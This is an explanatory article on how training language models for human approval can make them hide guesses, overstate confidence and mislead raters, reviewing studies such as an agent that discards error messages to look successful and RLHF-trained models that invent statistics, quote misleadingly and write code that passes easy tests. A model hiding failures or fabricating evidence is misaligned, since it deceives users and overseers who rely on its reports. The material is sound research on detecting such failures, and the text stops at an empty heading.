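# How optimising language models for human approval can lead them to hide guesses and hallucinations

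## How models are tuned for approval, and what it means to hide a guess

Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from a large body of text to generate more text. Developers tune these models partly on signs of human approval, such as which of two answers a paid rater prefers, whether a user clicks a thumbs-up, or how an answer does in a public vote. Approval is a reasonable guide to quality when the person judging an answer can check it. When they cannot, a confident guess may get more approval than "I don't know", and a model tuned on that approval may learn to guess without saying so.

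In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, which was then running the model GPT-4o, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. They report the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai, a researcher at ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, is the paper's first author, so the team knew the answer. ChatGPT replied that Kalai had completed the dissertation in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University, under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The title was wrong, and the year should have been 2001. A reader who did not already know this could not have told from the reply, because the title sounds like a dissertation in the field, the date is only a year out, and the sentence is worded just as it would be if the details were right. Two other popular models, from DeepSeek and Meta, gave different titles, universities and years just as confidently.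 None of the three searched the web.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

The first stage of building a model is pretraining. The developer adjusts the model, usually by having it repeatedly predict the next word, until the text it generates statistically resembles the training text. Models learn spelling and grammar well because these follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from such patterns. If the training text mentions it once or never, the model can still produce a date, but has little basis for favouring the true one over the other 364. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to such errors even if the training text contained no mistakes.

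A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question helpfully. Developers close much of that gap with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a learned prediction of human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, had them write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those. Approval came in afterwards, in three steps:

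1. Collect comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The team trained it to give the higher number to whichever answer the contractor had preferred.
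3. Optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The team added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model that pushes hard on an imperfect score will find answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

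In the third step, the reward model judges the answers in place of the contractors, so no person has to read them. It can mispredict the contractors' judgements, which can themselves be wrong. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. When the criteria clashed, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

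Even so, InstructGPT was no less truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, such as summaries, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included made-up material, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. This counts in favour of RLHF, but raters on those tasks can check the answer against the source, and the dissertation question comes with no source to check.

### What the formula records

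Most reward models rest on a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. It turns two scores into a probability that a judge will prefer one item to the other. With r(A) and r(B) as the scores of two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose answer A is the invented dissertation title and answer B is "I don't know", with made-up scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B. The difference r(B) − r(A) is −1.5, and exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the reward model predicts a probability of 1/1.22, or about 82%, that a rater would choose the invented title. Only the gap between the scores matters, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction.

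Training works in the opposite direction, starting from the raters' choices and searching for the scores that make those choices most probable. For each comparison, it computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the rater picked the title and 1.70 if the rater picked "I don't know". Lowering the average loss over many raters moves the predicted probabilities closer to the proportions of raters who chose each answer. If 82 in 100 raters pick the title, the average loss is lowest when the title's score is about 1.5 higher than the score for "I don't know".

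The gap would also be about 1.5 if the title were correct and raters picked it just as often. The formula has no term for truth, so truth can affect the scores only by affecting raters' choices. If the raters looked up the dissertation and 82 in 100 then preferred "I don't know", the gap would reverse, and optimisation would push the language model towards admitting ignorance. How well the procedure works therefore depends on what raters can and do check. Even a careful rater may have no good option, because, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often just the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong.

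### Which signals train a model and which help to select one

An approval signal here means any measure of how much people like a model's outputs, when a developer uses that measure to train or select a model. Developers can get this signal from paid raters, or replace the raters with an AI grader, a model that reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Users also supply ratings and side-by-side choices as they work. In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

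| Signal | What gets recorded | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Rankings or choices between answers | Train a model, through a reward model; also evaluate it |
| AI graders | A model's choice between two answers under a written principle | Train a model |
| User ratings | Thumbs-up, thumbs-down, side-by-side choices | Either, depending on the developer |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a sample of users | Help decide whether to release a version |
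| Public leaderboards | Visitors' votes between two models' answers | Compare models, and so help to select one |

The same approval data can be used both to evaluate a model and to train it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a measure in A/B tests and, in one update to GPT-4o, as an added reward in training. Selecting models by approval is a weaker pressure than training on it, because selection can only choose among versions that already exist. But a developer who builds several candidates and releases the one that users like best has still optimised for approval, even if no ratings were used in training.

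Approval is also not the only thing developers reward. OpenAI says the things it considers when setting rewards include whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, as well as whether users like them. So when a released model guesses confidently, approval is one of several possible causes. Showing that approval is responsible requires either an experiment that varies the approval signal or a developer's account of what changed in training.

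### Public input on how models should behave

"Societal approval metric" is a convenient but non-standard term for a signal that pools the approval of many people. The clearest example is a public voting leaderboard. "Societal" can also suggest attempts to let the public help decide how models should behave, which is a different idea.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports one such attempt. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements that won support in both of the opinion groups they found among the voters, reworded them as instructions for an AI grader, and used that grader to train a small model. One instruction was to prefer the response that "least endorses misinformation",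 but the grader still had to work out which statements were false.

OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries for a similar purpose in *Collective alignment* (2025). Each person ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts. The company compared the rankings with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and used the disagreements to revise it. Agreement was high on the principle that a model should express uncertainty. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had picked prompts on which the ideal behaviour might be a matter of opinion. People can favour candour about uncertainty as a rule and still choose a smooth answer over a hesitant one when the question is factual.

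Both exercises gathered people's views about rules. Anthropic also tested its trained model on standard measures of language understanding and mathematics, and it did as well as a model trained on the company's own rules. But neither exercise compared people's approval of factual answers with the accuracy of those answers, so neither can show whether pooled approval rewards false answers.

### Being wrong, guessing and misreporting

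A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes them similarly as "confident, plausible falsehoods". This definition depends only on the output, so it includes both a mistake that is common in the training text and a wrong date that the model made up, but excludes a made-up date that happens to be right.

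Instead of guessing, a model can abstain, which means declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It can also give a less precise answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30" when it is unsure of a date. How often it should do so depends on its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30% of those days. Similarly, a well-calibrated model should be right about nine times in ten when it states 90% confidence.

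Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, if raters like answers with references because references suggest research, a model can earn the same score by inventing them. Sycophancy is a narrower term for agreeing too readily with a user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, at the expense of truth. The invented dissertation title was not sycophantic, because the question contained no opinion to agree with.

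These terms do not settle how much a given answer hides. For that it helps to place cases on a scale of four steps:

1. an error the model has no sign of;
2. an undisclosed guess, meaning an answer given as if known although the model had little ground for it;
3. a guess backed by invented evidence or by a false claim of checking;
4. concealment chosen in order to mislead.

For the first step, an investigator would need to show that the answer is false and that the model shows no sign of doubt. The model should give the same answer when asked repeatedly, state high confidence when asked about it separately, and show no trace of uncertainty in its internal activity. Repetition alone is weak evidence, since a model can make the same guess every time. Because this step depends on finding no doubt, a better measurement could always detect some and move the case up the scale.

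Calling an answer an undisclosed guess requires positive evidence that the model had little basis for it. The simplest test is to ask again. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Three incompatible answers strongly suggest that the model didn't know, and the instruction had made it easy to abstain. A single reply, like the one from GPT-4o about the dissertation, can't show whether the model was guessing or would give the same wrong answer every time. But according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, one widely used chatbot also gave three different wrong titles for the dissertation. A guess that happens to be correct isn't a hallucination, but it is still undisclosed if the model doesn't say it is guessing.

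An investigator can find evidence of invented support outside the answer, by looking up the cited source or comparing a claim such as "I ran the tests" with the log of what the system did. If GPT-4o had added that it had checked the university catalogue online, a log with no web search would have shown that the claim was false. The developer can often read the log while the user sees only the claim, so the same sentence may hide the omission from the user but not from the developer. These checks don't show why the model made the claim. A model may produce a false reference in much the same way as it produces a false title, by generating text in the expected form.

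The fourth step requires the most evidence. It must be shown that the model in some sense represented the truth, for instance that it had not run a check, and that the effect on the reader helps explain why it wrote otherwise. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that measuring honesty requires comparing a model's output with its "belief". They had no way to infer its beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. Better evidence might come from written reasoning that sets out a plan to mislead, from false claims that appear only when the reader cannot check them, or from experiments that test whether altering the model's internal activity changes the claim. Each would have to be weighed against the simpler explanation that raters preferred answers that claimed a check. If they did, RLHF would make such claims more common whether or not the model represented the reader as someone to mislead.

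## Raters and reward models that prefer confident answers

If raters favour answers that sound sure, RLHF should raise a model's confidence faster than its accuracy. Researchers can check for this by measuring calibration before and after RLHF, usually with expected calibration error (ECE), which is roughly the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

### Measuring the gap

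To compute ECE, a researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin, the researcher takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average of these differences, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states a confidence each time:

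| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.10 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Suppose further training leaves the ten answers unchanged, but the model's stated confidence becomes 90% for every answer. All ten answers then fall in one bin, six of them are right, and the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

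If the model instead claimed 60% every time, the ECE would be zero, but a reader could no longer tell the stronger five answers from the weaker five. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.71 for the answers in the table. It would be 0.5, no better than chance, if the model stated the same confidence every time.

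A model's "confidence" can mean the number it writes when someone asks how sure it is, or the probability the network assigns to its answer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 used the probabilities. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after post-training, which includes RLHF and everything else the developer does after pretraining. This was an early sign that something in post-training harms calibration, but it doesn't establish whether optimising for approval was responsible. Chatbot users also normally see only the text the model writes, not these probabilities.

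### What preference training did to written confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the confidence that models express in writing. They asked small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters, to answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards.

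The ECE figures from Leng and colleagues are mixed, although they summarise the result as a clear loss of calibration. When Llama3-8B answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, ordinary RLHF lowered its ECE on four of six tests. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose on five of the six, but never by more than 0.017.

Llama probably became more confident on all six tests, and its calibration improved on four of them because its accuracy rose by more than its confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives the average confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% while its ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173, which implies that its average confidence rose from about 92.6% to 93.7%. The same calculation gives a rise on the other five tests.

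In that ordinary run, the training prompts didn't ask for a confidence rating, so the reward model had none to score. Leng and colleagues also ran a version in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a rating, and the same reward model scored it along with the answer. The table gives Llama's ECE on each test, with its accuracy in brackets.

| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with ratings scored |
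|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.861 (12%) | 0.884 (11%) | 0.895 (10%) |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.093 (87%) | 0.068 (91%) | 0.096 (90%) |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.208 (72%) | 0.173 (76%) | 0.222 (77%) |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.461 (41%) | 0.425 (47%) | 0.548 (44%) |
| Counting objects | 0.505 (48%) | 0.508 (49%) | 0.497 (50%) |
| Professional exams | 0.431 (48%) | 0.408 (50%) | 0.495 (50%) |

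When the ratings were scored, ECE was worse than before RLHF on five of the six tests for both Llama and Mistral. Llama's accuracy and ECE added up to about 99% or more on every test, as would happen if it gave a rating of "10" almost every time. It got about one in ten school maths questions right, and its AUC there was 0.5, so its ratings did not help identify the right answers.

Leng and colleagues tested whether the ratings prompts themselves might have caused some of this, for instance by making the training data more repetitive. They ran the same prompts with a reward model they had retrained to favour high ratings on better answers and low ratings on worse ones, and ECE was lower on all six tests for both models. Since the prompts were the same in both runs, the difference must come from how the reward model scored the answers. This is good evidence that a reward model can cause a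 language model to overstate its confidence, at least in small models that answer in this format.

### How reward models score a confidence rating

Leng and colleagues also tested reward models directly. They used RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. High ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ratings from 0 to 3. Each reward model then compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in the rating. A reward model that tracked quality would prefer the high rating on the better answer and the low rating on the worse one. Every reward model they tested tended to prefer the high rating in both cases, some much more strongly than others.

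In a harder test, the better answer had the low rating and the worse answer had the high one. The reward models chose the worse answer much more often than when neither answer had a rating. Removing the instruction that explained the scale weakened the bias but didn't eliminate it.

The source of the bias is less clear. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely contains confidence ratings, so the reward models are unlikely to have learned the bias from raters who compared a "9" with a "2". They may have learned it from raters who liked confident prose, or from text in which high numbers are associated with good things. "Worse" in RewardBench also doesn't always mean false, and it would be odd to send a user an answer that ends by rating itself two out of ten. Linking the bias to human approval requires evidence about how people judge answers.

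### How people judge assertive text

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two experiments with crowdworkers. In the first, one group rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important, and a different group marked the errors in the same texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A regression estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

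That ordering is reasonable for a request to summarise an article, since a refusal is useless and a summary with one mistake may still help. But for a question like the one about Adam Kalai's dissertation, it would favour a guess over "I don't know". The regression also counts only the errors that crowdworkers noticed.

The second experiment looked at whether tone affects what people notice. Hosking and colleagues had five models write 1,500 texts, some under hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". Another was to write authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked errors in the results, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of texts that each group marked as containing a factual error:

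| Style | Crowdworkers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most, even though the workers had been instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

The exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern. The researchers' subset covered five styles, so each figure is based on about 60 texts at most, and 12.5% is only a handful of errors. The researchers also describe their own annotations as not strictly unbiased. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why they contained fewer errors.

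People also gave assertive texts higher ratings. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness raises ratings or good answers come across as assertive because they are good. The hidden instructions provide some evidence that assertiveness affects ratings, because the researchers controlled them and the cautious texts got the lowest ratings. But the instruction to write as if unfamiliar with the topic changed the content as well as the tone, so the low ratings may partly reflect worse answers rather than a dislike of hedging. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin instead.

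Two studies from 2026 suggest that a chatbot's conversational or warm style can also make its errors easier to believe. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people fact-checking tools and found that some always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. They also found that a warmer style made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. Warmth isn't the same as confidence, since a chatbot can be friendly while admitting that it doesn't know. But people who rely on a chatbot's manner instead of checking its answers would be poor judges of whether an answer is a guess.

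### A reward designed to cause overconfidence

If approval of confident language is enough to damage calibration, rewarding a model directly for such language should damage it too. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried this on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Sahoo used no human raters and wrote the reward by hand to produce the effect, so the experiment can show what such a reward does but not whether real raters reward models this way.

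Each training prompt put a wrong answer to a trivia question in the user's mouth and asked the model whether it agreed. The reward had two terms:

- Agreement: +1 for agreeing with the wrong answer, −1 for disagreeing, and +0.2 for anything else.
- Confident wording: the share of a list of 11 expressions that appeared in the reply, capped at 0.5. The list included "certainly", "definitely", "absolutely" and "no doubt".

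The reply "Yes, absolutely, that is correct" would earn 1 for agreeing and 3/11 for its wording, or about 1.27 in total. The wording term is crude: as the formula is written, "I'm not sure" earns a small bonus for confidence because "sure" is on the list.

Sahoo trained the model on 3,000 questions, going through them twice. At each step the model wrote four replies to a prompt, and the algorithm raised the probability of replies that scored above the group's average. A control version learned to give the correct answers to the same questions. Sahoo then tested the original model and both trained versions on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as biology and world history.

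Despite the title, calibration didn't collapse. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the version Sahoo rewarded for confident agreement. The difference between the original and rewarded versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Accuracy also barely changed, from 55.6% for the original to 54.9% for the rewarded version.

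One possible reason is that the model already resisted this kind of pressure before training. Sahoo looked at three replies from the untrained model, and in two of them it corrected the planted answer. For instance, when told that Keanu Reeves had painted "The Dance Class", it replied that Reeves is an actor and suggested Edgar Degas. Training can only reinforce replies that the model produces, so if it rarely agreed with a wrong answer, there was little agreement to reinforce. Sahoo suggests that longer training would have a larger effect, and estimates that detecting a change this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions.

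The choice of measure may matter as much. The reward depended on the words in the written reply, but Sahoo calculated ECE from the probabilities the network gave to the options A to D before it wrote anything. A model could learn to say "certainly" far more often without changing those probabilities. In the experiment by Leng and colleagues, the reward model and the test both used the written rating, and the effect was large. Sahoo's result is therefore weak evidence that rewarding confident words harms the calibration of the model's underlying probabilities, and it provides little evidence on whether it harms the calibration of what users read.

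### Does a taste for confidence lead to overconfident models?

Hosking and colleagues show that people overlook errors in assertive text, and Leng and colleagues show that a reward model biased towards confidence can pass that bias on to the language model trained with it. No experiment cited here tests the whole argument by collecting judgements from raters who favour confident answers, fitting a reward model to those judgements, and measuring the calibration of the resulting language model.

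In a preliminary comparison of finished models, Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They take this as a hint that RLHF may raise assertiveness more than quality. But the two models differ in size, developer and training data, and Cohere had also tuned Command on preference scores, using a different method.

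The same comparison is also some of the best evidence against a simple link between approval and overconfidence. Command 52B was the least assertive of the five models for its quality, yet in the second experiment it received the highest average rating, 3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.52 for Llama 2. So raters don't always reward the most assertive model, and tuning on their preferences doesn't necessarily produce a highly assertive model.

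Raters might also respond better to caution limited to claims the model has reason to doubt. The cautious texts in that experiment were hesitant throughout, whether or not the model had reason to be. An answer that stated four facts plainly and flagged a fifth as a guess would be more useful, and raters may well prefer it to one that stated all five with equal confidence. That preference would fit the support for expressing uncertainty in OpenAI's survey. If raters do have it, RLHF would encourage models to express doubt where it is warranted.

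But raters would need to know where a hedge belongs. Someone who can't tell that the fifth fact is shaky sees one answer with a hedge and one without, and the hedge looks like a flaw. The crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found in ordinary, uninstructed text, so they would often be in this position. The case for a link is therefore strongest where checking is hard, which is also where users most need a warning.

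When a model learns to write "10" after nearly every answer, users can't tell from its ratings which answers are guesses, though a developer with an answer key can still find out by comparing the ratings with the results. These experiments don't show that the models represented the truth and overstated their confidence in order to mislead. In the version of Leng and colleagues' experiment where the ratings were scored, the reward model favoured high numbers, and training made them more common.

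## Raters short of time: the 2024 experiment on misleading answers

Raters can miss a false claim even when they have time to look it up, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment did. Many raters have less opportunity to check. They may see an agent's final report but not the commands it ran, or have three minutes to judge an answer about a text that takes 15 minutes to read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what a model did. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models and measured how often people with little time accepted their wrong answers.

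### An agent that hides its error messages

In the main example in Lang and colleagues, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers on a user's computer, and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log file, and the agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards any error messages. This doesn't affect whether CUDA installs successfully. But if the installation fails, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped.

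The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and 10 for CUDA. It loses 5 for a failed attempt and, in this example, 1 more for hiding the failure. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried.

| What happens after the drivers are in | True total | Total the rater believes |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
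| CUDA fails and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops without trying | 1 | −2 |

The rater can't tell the last two rows apart, so the rater gives both the average of −5 and 1. An agent that always tries to install CUDA with normal logging averages 3.5 points, which is also what the rater believes. An agent that discards error messages averages 3.0, but the rater believes it averages 4.5. Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything that happened, so it trains the agent to discard the messages.

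A more suspicious rater could prevent this. If p is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure after seeing a silent log, and r is the penalty for hiding, then hiding looks better whenever p < 5/(5 + r). With a penalty of 1 point the threshold is 5/6, so the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues also trained agents on the choices of a simulated rater, and the agents switched from hiding errors to normal logging at the predicted threshold.

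But a rater's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten. The agent should stop after the drivers and keep the 1 point, since trying with normal logging averages −2.5. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will value stopping at −4.4. RLHF then favours the attempt, and the agent loses an average of 3.5 points to show that it isn't hiding anything.

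### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues generalise from these examples. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward. They write J(π) for the policy's average true return and J_obs(π) for the average return that raters believe they saw. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs, but the developer wants the one with the highest J.

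They then split the raters' mistakes into two parts. E⁺(π) is the average amount by which raters overestimate the return, counting zero whenever they don't, and E⁻(π) is the same for underestimates. With π* as a policy that is best by the true measure, the two failures are:

- Deceptive inflation: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*). Raters overestimate the policy by more, and it looks better to them. In the first example, the overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5.
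- Overjustification: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*). Raters underestimate the policy by less, but it does worse. With the suspicious rater, the underestimate falls from 5.4 to 0 and the true return from 1 to −2.5.

The theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If π_obs maximises J_obs but not J, and π* maximises J but not J_obs, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with π*.

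The reasoning is short. For any policy, the gap between apparent and true return is the overestimates minus the underestimates:

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so the left side is larger for π_obs. The right side must be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ completes the definition of deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ completes the definition of overjustification.

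"Deceptive" here means that the policy systematically gives raters false beliefs and scores better because of it. The policy need not represent the raters' beliefs or want to change them. This kind of deception need not go beyond the third step on the four-step scale of concealment.

The theorem describes idealised raters who weigh every possible explanation of a log by its probability, and it assumes that training finds the best policy. It also depends on raters having inaccurate beliefs about the agent's policy. If a rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, because a rater who knew that the agent discards errors would no longer take a silent log as a sign that there were none.

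Telling the training algorithm what raters believe led to the best policy in three of the four cases that Lang and colleagues simulated. It did not help in the case worked through above, where the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded messages, so the rater's choices can't show how much each way of succeeding is worth, even with more ratings of the same logs.

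### Three rewards and two tasks

A log that leaves out an error is one kind of limited view. A full text that the rater has no time to read is another, and it is the one Wen and colleagues studied. They distinguish three rewards:

- true correctness, which takes people without time limits, or a full set of tests, to establish;
- human judgement, meaning whether a rater with limited time accepts the output;
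- the training reward, an automatic stand-in for human judgement, and the only one of the three that training optimises.

A model can score well on a training reward with output that any person would reject. Developers can usually catch that by reading a few examples. Wen and colleagues set out to test whether the same training also raises human approval without raising correctness. The danger is that reading a few examples might then reassure the developer.

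| | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | QuALITY, questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens | APPS, competition-style coding problems |
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters |
| What the model writes | A choice between two answers, with an argument for it | A Python program |
| True correctness | Matches the choice of readers without a time limit | Passes every test, 34 on average |
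| Raters | 35 | 10 |
| Time per item | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

Tokens are the pieces of words that language models process, and 5,000 of them come to roughly 3,700 words of English.

The team tried two reward models for question answering. One was specific to the task and trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The other was general and trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public voting leaderboard.

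The team built a stand-in for the programming reward model by hand because it had too few human judgements to train one. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

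The raters were fairly well qualified. Most of the question-answering raters described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and the programming raters were students with Python experience. After a practice round, the team dropped 10 of the 45 people first hired for question answering, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and never judged the same question twice.

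### What happened to the raters' judgements

After RLHF, raters approved more of the outputs in all three versions of the experiment, but correctness barely changed. With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reanalyses the result. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in the mix of questions could not affect it.

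| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters had an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. On question answering, they also gave wrong answers the highest confidence rating more often.

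Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters or a drop in effort could explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result did not come from just a few people. Raters also kept trying, using the full three minutes on question answering for both versions of the model. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, which had only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049, than for question answering, where the p-value was 0.003 with either reward.

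The team also repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the original training. This suggests that the original reward, rather than optimisation itself, caused the larger increase.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

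Before RLHF, the model already made up evidence when answering questions, but often did it badly. Some of the evidence was nonsensical or supported the other answer. After training, its inventions were more convincing. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. The trained model invented a passage full of precise economic figures for Britain, the United States and Australia to support the wrong answer. A rater agreed that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

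The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who checked the quotations. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. After training, it tended to argue for its chosen answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

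The programs changed in a similar way. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters who couldn't follow the code relied on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.1% for the earlier model's program. The rater spotted a missing condition in the earlier model's program by reading it, but accepted the trained model's program after it passed three tests.

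Invented quotations and statistics belong on the third step of the scale, a guess backed by made-up evidence. They misled the raters, who had the passage but not enough time to read it, but would not have misled someone with the answer key. The programs are harder to place because one that passes easy tests and fails hard ones contains an error but no false claim that it has been checked.

Wen and colleagues have no evidence that the models intended to mislead anyone. They tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect at detecting deliberately planted deception in another model, but it did little or no better than chance on theirs.

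### What the models could not read

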